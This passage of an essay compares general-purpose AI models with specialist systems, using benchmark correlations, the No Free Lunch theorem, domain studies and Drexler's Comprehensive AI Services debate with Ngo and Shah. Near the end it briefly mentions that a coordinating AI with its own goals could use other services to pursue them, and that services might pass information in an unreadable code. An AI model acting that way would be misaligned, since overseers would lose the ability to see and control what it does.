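The fall to 77% may not reflect specialisation either. Krakauer attributes it to developers moving in different directions, but the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. As scores approach a test's maximum, the differences between models shrink and depend more on luck, which lowers the correlations even if no developer has specialised.

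Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations left after removing the general factor are negative, and concludes that there are trade-offs between abilities. Much of this result follows from arithmetic, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor. Once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. If those scores vary by about the same amount on each benchmark, their average correlation must be close to −1/4, whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The differences between pairs of benchmarks may still be meaningful, since the remaining scores for competition maths correlate with those for hard science questions, and those for school maths correlate with those for coding.

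The general factor is still large in his own figures. No second component passed parallel analysis in any group big enough to test.

### Why scores rise together

Some of the correlation comes from the calendar. Suppose two abilities have nothing to do with each other, but each improves by 20 points a year, and individual models vary around each trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation across models is

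r = trend variance / (trend variance + 25)

For models released evenly over three years, the trend covers 60 points and has a variance of 60²/12, or 300, so the correlation is 0.92. For models released over six months, the trend covers 10 points and the correlation is 0.25, even though the abilities are equally unrelated in both cases.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, some of which compare models released years apart. Krakauer and Zhu tried to remove the trend over time. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. In Zhu's, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33. When Zhu counted each base model only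 once, the drop was 24.1 points. Most of the general factor seems to remain, so models that are better than others of their time at one thing tend to be better at other things too.

Model size probably accounts for some of the remaining correlation between tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on one large leaderboard looked like a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This effect of size makes reasoning harder to measure. It also matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build a specialist, because if bigger models are better at everything, the developer of a general model gets many abilities from one large training run.

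Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that do many things. Abilities would then rise together even though improving one doesn't improve the others.

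AI's history offers support for both separate and general progress. AlphaGo could only play Go, but a few years later general language models overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced maths, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence that abilities rise separately. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement carried over to other fields. But this training may also carry over widely, and we can't tell from benchmark scores whether it does.

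If the link between AI abilities is deep, a specialist's rivals get better at its task whatever they work on. If the link is contingent, they improve at that task only as long as they keep paying to, and a company with one task may be willing to pay more for it than a company with thousands.

### No chess engines in the sample

All of these studies compare general-purpose language models with each other. A chess engine or a protein model could not attempt most of the tests. Leaving such specialists out greatly affects the result, as the toy example shows. If we keep the same tests and three general models but add three specialists, each scoring 100 on its own test and 0 on the other two, all the correlations turn negative, at just under −0.4. The first component's share falls from 79% to 46%, barely more than the second's.

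The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate AI systems on a fixed list of abilities, similarly objects that factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, because it works on differences between models. The team also thinks it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. I think both can be true if the factors describe only how models differ. If every model were very good at recalling facts and very bad at running a long project, their abilities would be very jagged, but the jaggedness would be the same in each and would not show up as a factor.

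The method also does not measure how good the models are. Rescaling removes each test's average, so if all three general models scored 30 points lower in maths, the first component would still account for 79% of the variation. A specialist could therefore far outperform every general model in a study, however strong the general factor was. A weak general factor would not guarantee specialists a market either, because one developer could pay to build all the separate abilities into one model.

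Judging by these studies, the general model that leads overall will probably also be among the leaders in a specialist's field, and a new model that is better at most things will probably be better in that field too. The differences between models that overall ability doesn't explain suggest that a developer can still gain an edge in a chosen field by concentrating on it, as Anthropic seems to have done with coding. But they can't show how large the edge would be for a system that did nothing else.

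Choosing the abilities in advance is one way to avoid depending on the sample of models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates how much each test question demands of 18 abilities, then builds a profile of each of 15 language models from the questions it could answer. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, both from unfamiliar tasks, the model's profile correctly predicted which was which about 73–85% of the time, depending on the model. A model's profile doesn't change when other models join the sample, so this method could in principle describe a specialist as well, though all 15 models were general-purpose.

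Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers have not trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the models saw in training. A developer could run a more direct test by training a general model on one skill and measuring how much its other skills change. Finding out whether a specialist does better than a general model would still require giving both the same task.

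## When does a specialist beat a generalist at the same task?

Researchers have compared specialised and general systems on the same tasks in mathematics, medicine, astronomy and laboratory science. General models have won most of these comparisons, although some of the specialists were general models with extra training or software added. Specialists still lead at chess, and probably at predicting protein structures and the weather.

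In theory, specialists should do better than this. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argued in February 2026 that limited resources favour specialisation in AI, as they do in biology and business. An animal adapted to many habitats is rarely the best in any of them, and a firm that falls too far behind in its own market fails. They think we should use different AIs for protein folding and for household tasks such as folding laundry.

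### No free lunch

The mathematical argument for specialists is the No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997. If you average over every possible problem, weighted equally, all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases.

Suppose three yes-or-no symptoms determine, in some unknown way, whether a patient has an illness. There are eight combinations of symptoms, and an algorithm has learned the right diagnosis for six of them. The other two could turn out in four ways: both ill, both healthy, or one of each in either order. Whatever the algorithm guesses, it will get both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, it gets 50% right, the same as tossing a coin.

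Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at literally everything, and that an algorithm outperforms others by suiting its target problem. Both conclusions follow, but neither favours narrow systems over broad ones. An algorithm that only diagnosed this illness would also average 50%. To do better, it needs an assumption, such as that patients with similar symptoms tend to have similar illnesses. Much the same assumption may help a mechanic diagnose cars.

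The average in the no free lunch theorem also includes a vast number of problems that nobody will ever face. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost all the data sets in this average have no pattern that would allow a much shorter description. By a simple count, fewer than one in a thousand files of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits. Real data sets compress very well, and modern neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Even networks designed for images have biases that are useful for tables of unrelated data. The theorem therefore rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem, but it allows one that is very good at most of the problems people have.

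### Dividing the effort

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a developer who spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This is a separate argument from the theorem, and a better one, because it also applies to the tasks people care about. It is weaker the more that training for one task helps with the others.

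Suppose a general developer spreads 100 units of effort evenly over 100 tasks, while a specialist spends 5 units on just one. If nothing carries over between tasks, the generalist has put only 1 unit into the specialist's task and loses. If 10% of the effort on each of the other tasks carries over, the generalist has the equivalent of 1 + 99 × 0.10 = 10.9 units and wins easily. The two are level when

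1 + 99s = 5

which makes s, the share that carries over, about 4%. Real training doesn't add up this neatly, but with enough tasks even a little transfer can outweigh a specialist's concentration.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another, which is called negative transfer. This happens when the tasks together need more capacity than the model has, or when they push its parameters in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and one task needs w = 1 while another needs w = −1. If the error is the squared distance from the right value, two specialists can each reach an error of 0. A single model for both tasks has the lowest total error at w = 0, where its error on each task is 1.

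If the model has a second number, v, it can use w + v for the first task and w − v for the second. With w = 0 and v = 1, it makes no errors on either. In this example, the tasks no longer conflict once the model has enough parameters and can tell them apart.

Many large models similarly contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this routing as an acknowledgement that specialisation works. They expect a do-everything system to fall short of a protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, through routing or submodels. But this exception undermines much of their case, because one company can train all the experts together and sell them as a single general model. Separate specialist products may therefore be unnecessary even if a system needs specialisation internally.

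### Is anything really general?

LeCun had already argued in public with Demis Hassabis about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun dismissed the concept on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain, like an idealised computer, can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, which makes it extremely general.

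Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems, even if brains are roughly equivalent to idealised computers, which they doubt. We feel general because we don't notice the problems we can't handle. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

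Hassabis and his critics may both be right, because he is describing a learner without limits and they are describing one with limits. But a hospital can't use either claim to decide whether to buy a medical model. The tasks it cares about are all among the small fraction of possible tasks that people can handle, and a general model has learned from much of what people have written about those tasks.

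### Knowledge and focus

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise. In chess, massive search beat programs designed to capture how grandmasters understand the game. Much the same happened in speech recognition and computer vision. This seems to weaken the case for specialist systems, which usually rests on their expertise in a field.

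Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. As computing power grows, the developers of a protein-folding system need to know less about proteins, but they still benefit from training it only on proteins. The developers of DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games, and trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaFold's designers originally built in a lot of knowledge about how protein chains can bend. They dropped some of it in AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, which still handles only molecules.

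So the bitter lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. The harder problem for specialists is the cost of training. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of processor time to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A company that sells only to lawyers can't recover such a cost from customers in every field, as the developer of a general model can. But it can take a model like Llama, which Meta gives away, and train it further on legal texts.

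Many specialised language models inherit most of their ability from a general model, and they have to compete with general models released later.

### Mathematics: silver, then gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school pupils, with six very hard problems. Two specialised systems together reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and a general model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

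Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the 2024 systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Its developers first trained a version of Gemini, their general model, to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into formal ones. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs and learned from each one that passed the check. It kept training during the contest on variations of the contest problems.

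AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a program for geometric deduction, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, and their combined score was one point short of a gold medal.

Gemini Deep Think, the 2025 winner, worked directly from the official wording, as Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported. The conditions were quite different:

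| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the problems | formal versions, which people wrote by hand | official text |
| Time | minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | within the contest's 4.5-hour limit |
| Markers | two prominent mathematicians, using the IMO's rules | IMO coordinators |

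OpenAI announced the same score in 2025 for an experimental general reasoning model, with three former medallists as markers.

The general model was more convenient because nobody had to translate the problems for it. The need for translation also limits which problems a specialist can attempt. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system's formal language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66% for its predecessor. The system solved 84% of all the problems, close to the maximum its language allowed.

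But the systems on both sides of this comparison mixed specialised and general AI. AlphaProof contained a pre-trained language model, and AlphaGeometry 2 was partly based on Gemini's design. Deep Think had extra training on mathematical reasoning and proofs, a collection of high-quality solutions to consult, and hints on how to approach IMO problems. The problems also changed between the two years, and Luong and Lockhart give no 2025 score for the specialised systems. The IMO confirmed that Deep Think's answers were correct, but it did not check the model or how Google used it.

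General models have since gone far beyond school contests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level mathematics, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. *Xpertbench*, a 2026 test of professional work from ByteDance, still describes FrontierMath as so hard that leading models solve fewer than 2% of its problems. Astra's score doesn't compare general models with specialists directly, but it leaves a specialised system almost no room to do better on the Tier 4 problems.

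Specialised software may still be better at checking proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, while a general model can write a persuasive proof with a mistake in it. Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful systems to combine fluent language with formal checking.

### Astronomy and laboratory science

*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, September 2026) compares language models on 204 text-only questions from a US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5 graded each answer as correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). In most of the model names, the number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

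| Model | Type | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | general | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 68.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | general | 65.4% |
| AstroSage 70B | astronomy | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | general | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | general | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | general | 12.0% |
| AstroSage 8B | astronomy | 10.0% |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | astronomy | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 1.7% |

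The best general models scored about twice as high as the best astronomy model. Specialisation did seem to help among models of the same size, since AstroSage 70B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 7 points. Lama and colleagues found a similar gain for AstroSage 8B over Llama 3.1 8B, but that is less convincing because their Llama 3.1 8B appears not to have been trained to follow instructions. The older Llama 3 8B, with that training, beat both.

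GPT-OSS 20B, a small, open general model from OpenAI, roughly equalled the astronomy specialist AstroSage 70B with less than a third as many parameters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.8% and AstroSage 36.3%. Any gain from AstroSage's astronomy training was no larger than the difference between two general models.

Lama and colleagues don't regard this as a definitive test of specialisation, because nobody had adapted the strongest current models to astronomy. The olympiad questions are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

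General models also did better on average at interpreting evidence from laboratory science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about spectra, microscope images and other evidence from chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model scored 29.0%.

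All four science models belong to one family, Intern, so a weakness in that family could explain much of the gap. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in model size and training. The general models were still better on this test, which is enough for a chemist choosing between the two kinds, but a developer can't conclude from it whether training a general model on more chemistry would make it worse.

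### What medical training does to a model

A fairer test of specialisation compares a model with a copy of it that has been trained further. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on medical text. Both models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options and decide whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon.

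The original model scored slightly higher than the medical model on definitions, 76.1% to 74.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. Its lead was clearer at spotting jargon, where it scored 58.8% to the medical model's 53.1%, and guessing would get 50%. The medical model was overconfident and labelled too many terms as jargon. Of the 368 questions that only the original model got right, 367 were cases where the medical model had labelled an ordinary term as jargon.

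Keng and Sun then reduced the influence of a few components inside the medical model, and the gap closed. The extra training had probably made the model rely too heavily on the parts that favour jargon, rather than erasing its knowledge. In this case, which covers only one medical model and one narrow skill, specialising made the model worse at part of its own speciality.

### Clinical tools

Finished medical products do better than medically trained models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, as more accurate, useful and complete than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They also rated its sources as better and easier to check.

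An earlier study had found the opposite on several measures. Its questions came from a company's ChatGPT system, while the questions on which OpenEvidence did better came from OpenEvidence. People probably learn what to ask the tool they use, so each set of questions may have favoured the tool it came from. General models might also have done better with prompts tailored to each model.

When general AI models graded the study's clinical answers, their rankings often differed from the experts', and the models were too confident in those rankings. This is a reason not to read much into small differences in the astronomy scores.

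A product like this can be specialised without containing a specialised model. Doctorina, the diagnostic system in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), has separate components for different tasks, including one that questions the patient. The components run on four general OpenAI models: o3 acts as the doctor, GPT-5 processes attachments and writes the final recommendation, and two smaller models handle jobs such as translation and finding references. If such a product beats a plain chatbot, its advantage comes from how its developers organised general models around one job.

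### The same model in a narrower setting

How a system is organised can make a large difference even when the underlying model stays the same. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on 496 long tasks involving search, coding, reasoning and using software tools. In the domain-specific setting, each model received only the tools for the type of task it was doing. In the general setting, called General AgentBench, it received the tools for every type and had to work out which it needed.

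All ten models did worse on average in the general setting. The average loss was about 19% of the original score, and losses ranged from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5's score fell from 60.9 to 47.1. The losses also varied a lot by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, lost 61% of its score on reasoning but nothing on coding.

A narrow setting removes distractions, but it can also remove useful tools. A few models got better at searching because they found uses for tools from other fields. In one case, an agent that needed details of an AI model looked it up in an online catalogue, which gave it more information than ordinary web search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both search tests, by 43% and 26%.

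Li and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to distract. With those models, though, a business could have had much of the benefit of a specialist by giving a general model fewer tools, without training anything. The general model's developer could offer the same narrow setting as an option, also without extra training.

### Where specialists still lead

As far as public results show, no language model playing on its own comes close to the best chess engines. In August 2025 the data-science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general models. OpenAI's o3 won, and Carlsen guessed that it was playing at an Elo rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The best engines are rated above 3,500. Models have improved a great deal since o3, but the gap was very large. A general model with a computer can also download the Stockfish engine and play its moves,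 but the winner would then be a composite system that includes a specialist.

Weather forecasting also suits specialists, in this case because each forecast contains so much data. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with about 235 million numbers and predicts their values six hours later. A language model that had to write out such a forecast digit by digit would be far too slow, even if it understood meteorology well.

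GraphCast and AlphaFold took much less computing to train than general models do. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, or about 34,000 core-hours, while Llama took 31 million hours on much faster processors. A general model's extra computing is of little help on a specialist task if hardly any of it is used on the right kind of data.

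The evidence that specialists beat general models in these two fields is mostly indirect. The specialists' developers compared them with laboratory results, physical simulations and other specialised programs, because those were the serious alternatives. Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold as the prime example of successful specialisation, but they infer that a generalist would be worse at protein folding and report no test of this.

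### Predicting the winner

The type of data is probably the best guide to which model will do better. A general model has an advantage on text, code and ordinary pictures because it was trained on enormous amounts of them. A specialist has a better chance with atmospheric grids, protein structures or readings from a machine that only a few laboratories own.

How much a task overlaps with language and reasoning matters even within one profession. Astronomy olympiad questions require physics, algebra and careful reading. A general model learns all three from other subjects, which may be why its lead was so large. By contrast, few other tasks help a model learn to predict how a protein folds.

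General models still perform unevenly across language-based work, which leaves some areas where specialists could beat them. On *Xpertbench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance but only 42.84% in science and engineering, where a specialist may have a better chance of beating it. But a low score may just mean that the work is hard for any current system, and the science models did no better than general ones on laboratory evidence.

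Specialists have an advantage in tasks that need precision. In Han and colleagues' test, the typical model's most common cause of error was reading images imprecisely, such as taking the wrong value from a spectrum. The models could recognise the type of graph but measured it poorly. A program built to measure peaks in spectra would be a strong competitor there. Giving general models tools reduced the problem. All eleven models that tried web search, in most cases along with a program for running code, improved, and one went from 36.6% to 45.5%.

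The last condition is whether developers have enough computing power and data to train a specialist. AlphaFold's developers needed a modest amount of computing power and a public archive of protein structures. A legal or medical model needs broad language ability before it can learn law or medicine, so its developers usually have to build on a general model. They then have to keep adapting newer general models, because the next one may improve by more than their own training adds.

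A hospital might want one system to detect irregular heartbeats in electrical recordings and another to write discharge letters. The first task involves an unusual kind of data, precise measurement and a clear right answer, and a small model can learn it from labelled recordings. I expect a specialist to do better at this task, at least until general models train on many similar recordings. A general model with access to the hospital's records and a restricted set of tools would probably write better letters than a model trained only on medicine. Running costs could still change what the hospital buys, especially if it has thousands of patients to monitor day and night.

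## Can a collection of specialised services amount to general intelligence?

A hospital that has bought one AI system to read heartbeats and another to write letters could eventually own a specialised system for every task its staff had thought of. It is less clear whether such a collection could also take on tasks nobody had thought of, as a general system should. Drexler argues at length that it could in a 2019 report, where he calls the idea Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

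### From one service to all of them

In Drexler's model, an AI service delivers a bounded result to a client, using bounded resources and bounded time. One of his examples is a machine translation system, which may need to know a lot about history and engineering to translate a book well, but its job ends when the translation is done. The client can be a person or another program, so a complex service can hand parts of its work to narrower ones.

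General intelligence takes more than a long list of services, because some tasks will always be missing from the list. Drexler's main step is to treat the ability to develop new abilities as one more service. A client describes what it needs, and a development service designs, trains, tests and releases a system, then improves it after use. A program can add a skill by building a second program that has it, without changing itself the way a human brain changes when it learns.

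Developing AI also consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, an improvement in one speeds up work on the others, and the new tools improve services of every kind. Drexler thinks progress could become extremely fast this way without any one program rewriting itself.

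In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the collection has general ability even if no single service does. Drexler says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something CAIS couldn't has either misunderstood the model or doesn't believe it would work.

This makes part of his claim true by definition, since a collection that can build any service can do any task. Two questions remain open: whether anybody can build a development service that good, and whether the collection would work as well as a single system with the same abilities. Most criticism has been about the second question.

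Drexler expects a collection of services because of the division of labour. Companies can do things that no individual can, largely because their chemists, accountants and engineers learn different things at the same time and don't need to know much about each other's work. He expects the same of AI, and argues that a single system with all these abilities would need the same divisions inside itself, where nobody could see them. He cites a 2017 translation network whose thousands of small internal experts came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. But those experts were parts of one network, like the experts inside today's large models, so the example doesn't show that specialists have to be separate systems.

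### Matching requests to services

Thousands of services are of little use unless each request reaches the right one. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services cover larger regions.

He also suggests how to build this. A neural network can turn a request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and do the same for each service. Developers train it so that requests land close to the services that handle them well. A common measure of closeness between a request q and a service s is

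cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose each task and each service is described by only three numbers, for how much it involves molecules, text and images. A request to summarise what is known about a compound's side effects might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). A service that predicts toxicity from a molecule's structure, at (1, 0, 0), scores 0.6. One that reads chemistry papers, at (0.8, 0.6, 0), scores 0.96, the highest, so the request goes there. One that reads X-rays, at (0, 0, 1), scores 0.

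Real embeddings have up to thousands of numbers, most with no simple meaning. Searching them is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm, used by the retailer Alibaba to recommend products, that found the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds. He thinks the picture of tiles would still be useful if engineers found a better way to do the matching.

### Designing a drug

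Drexler doesn't follow a single job through the model, but his discussion of biomedical research provides most of the pieces. Suppose that a health agency wants a new antibiotic. The job might go like this:

1. A consulting service asks the agency which infections matter most, which side effects it would accept and how much it can spend. The service delivers a specification and stops.
2. Several planning services propose ways to divide up the job, and other services look for flaws in the proposals. People at the agency choose a plan.
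3. The matching system finds a service for each part. One service identifies a protein that the bacterium can't live without, and a second predicts the protein's shape. Others propose molecules that might block it, predict which would be toxic and work out how to make them.
4. A laboratory makes the 20 most promising molecules and tests them. The planning services revise the plan in light of the results.
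5. People decide whether to go on to animal tests and clinical trials, as the law requires. Services help them by predicting the consequences and what patients and regulators are likely to object to.
6. The agency gets a drug, or good evidence that this protein was the wrong target. Development services use the failed predictions to train better versions for the next client.

Each of these services has a finite task smaller than curing infections, and the plan connects them.

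### When no service fits

Now suppose that the protein changes shape when it binds to a metal ion, and no existing service can predict this. The request has landed in a gap between the tiles. Drexler proposes a series of fallbacks, each broader and slower than the last:

| Where the request lands | What happens | Cost of first use |
|---|---|---|
| On a tile | an existing service does the task | low |
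| Close to a tile | developers or a development service train the nearest service a little further | some data and computing |
| In a gap of a familiar kind | a training service builds a new model | more data and computing |
| Far from everything | research services look for a suitable design, training method and data | highest |

Whatever fills the gap becomes a new tile, so the next client with the same problem won't have to wait.

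Developing a new service for a task is efficient only if the service will be reused. If it costs F to develop and c per use to run, the average cost over n uses is F/n + c. With a development cost of $200,000 and a running cost of $50, each use costs $70 if there are 10,000 uses, but $20,050 if there are only ten. We value capable colleagues largely because they can handle problems that come up only once. A system that could learn such a task from a page of instructions would have a great advantage over one that needed a new service for it.

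The fallbacks also need data. If nobody has measured how such proteins change shape, a laboratory has to do it, and faster AI research won't speed up the growth of the bacteria. A single general system would have the same difficulty, though it might need fewer measurements if it could use what it had learned about other proteins.

The matching system also has to detect the gap, which is a more awkward problem. It learns from existing tasks and services where to place requests, so it will be least reliable for a task unlike any of them. It might send the request about metal ions to a service that predicts rust. Recognising the kind of problem is a large part of intelligence, and the tile picture relies on the embedding to do most of it.

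### Jobs that don't divide

Richard Ngo's post on Thinking Complete argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. His objections to CAIS as a form of general intelligence mostly concern the difficulty of combining less powerful services.

The first is that many tasks don't split into separate parts. Ngo gives the example of writing his own post. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide the understanding of an idea between several services, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that did the writing.

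Drexler answers that most knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. He told the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had written a summary of the report, that he expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. He thought this was due to the tasks themselves, not the limits of human brains. Shah suspected that human limits were the cause, but said he didn't know how to argue for this.

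The drug example supports Drexler's view well, because a chemist can propose molecules without knowing how to recruit patients for a trial. Ngo's post is a much better example for Ngo's view, because nearly every sentence depends on the same understanding. Drexler could assign the whole post to one service, since he allows a service with a narrow task to have very broad knowledge. But a service is hardly specialised if it can understand a new 200-page report, discuss it with its author and write a good critique.

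Even when a job can be divided among specialised services, details can be lost in the hand-offs between them. If each of ten hand-offs has a 5% chance of dropping an important detail, all the important details get through only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Checks can raise this figure, and human organisations spend a lot on them. A single system avoids most of these hand-offs, so it can be somewhat worse at each part and still do the whole job as well.

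### Designed joins and learned ones

Ngo objects to the idea that people should specify what each part of an AGI does, or even be able to understand it, though not to an AGI having parts. He thinks we aren't clever enough to find the best way to divide an AGI up. CAIS depends on each service having a known task; otherwise, he says, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

His evidence is the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final output and the system learns the intermediate steps. For example, a speech translator might have one part that transcribes the words and another that translates them. If the designers pass only text between the parts, the second part loses the tone of voice that showed the speaker was being sarcastic. A network trained end to end, from speech in one language to speech in another, can use tone of voice when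 doing so improves the translation.

Drexler questions what it would mean to train a truly general system end to end, since conversation, driving and AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, and so no single "end" to train towards. He also thinks separate parts can make a system more robust. A driving system trained only on roads may not expect a child to run after a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A separate service that models human behaviour could learn this elsewhere and supply it to the driving system.

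In his summary, Shah agreed with Drexler that capable services would probably come before a single general agent, since structured systems work with less computing power. But he expected the single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. In the exchange that followed, he conceded that a modular system would cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on, but still thought that an integrated system with enough data, computing power and size would do better at any particular task.

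Drexler replied that a broad system would be more like a wide network of services than a long chain, and that end-to-end training makes more sense for a chain. He also said that the connections between services need not be crude. Services can exchange embeddings, which carry more information than words, and developers can train together two services that often work as a pair. Shah pointed out that the services would then be harder to distinguish and understand. For example, the translator's two halves could learn to pass on sarcasm in a code that nobody could read.

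About two years later, Shah restated his view more usefully. He said that each task has some level of data, computing power and model size above which end-to-end training does better than a structured system, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. As all three grow, single systems take over tasks that structured systems used to do, while people build new structured systems for still harder tasks. If he is right, collections of services would nearly always do the hardest tasks AI can manage, but those tasks would keep changing.

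This fits what has happened since fairly well. Drexler's point that there is no single goal turned out to matter less than it seemed, because so many tasks can be expressed as text. Predicting the next word gave developers one training objective that covered translation, law, programming and much else. It helps less with driving or protein structures, where the inputs and outputs look nothing like text.

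### Shared abilities

Ngo's point that it is efficient to merge services that need the same faculties is also an objection to CAIS. He adds that the merged system would be better still if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. He says it would then be the usual kind of AGI rather than a service.

Drexler agrees that tasks overlap, but he would make the common ability a service that the other services use. A legal service and a medical service can use the same language service, and training it for one improves it for both. He regards this as a powerful form of transfer between tasks.

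A single general system and a collection of specialised services can both avoid training the same ability many times, so the choice between them depends on how much information the services would have to exchange. An accounts program that needs an exchange rate can request one number, but a legal service that needs help with reasoning has to pass on the whole case, which leaves it little to do itself. Abilities that a task needs at every step are therefore likely to end up in the system that performs the task, while those it needs occasionally can remain outside.

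Nearly every step of office work requires reading, reasoning and planning, so Ngo's objection is strong there. It is weaker for a task like predicting a protein's shape, which few other tasks need and which takes one request and one answer.

### Who coordinates the services?

A person or system has to turn a request such as "find us an antibiotic" into a plan. Ngo thinks that combining services for unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. An overseer that could do this for any task might need superhuman planning ability and might have to run for a very long time to carry out its plans. If it also had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

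Drexler treats coordination as another service, one whose demands are limited. A manager at a chemical plant has to know what the chemists and accountants need from each other, but not most of what they know. He also thinks people can keep making the important decisions, because an AI that could make excellent decisions could offer them excellent options instead.

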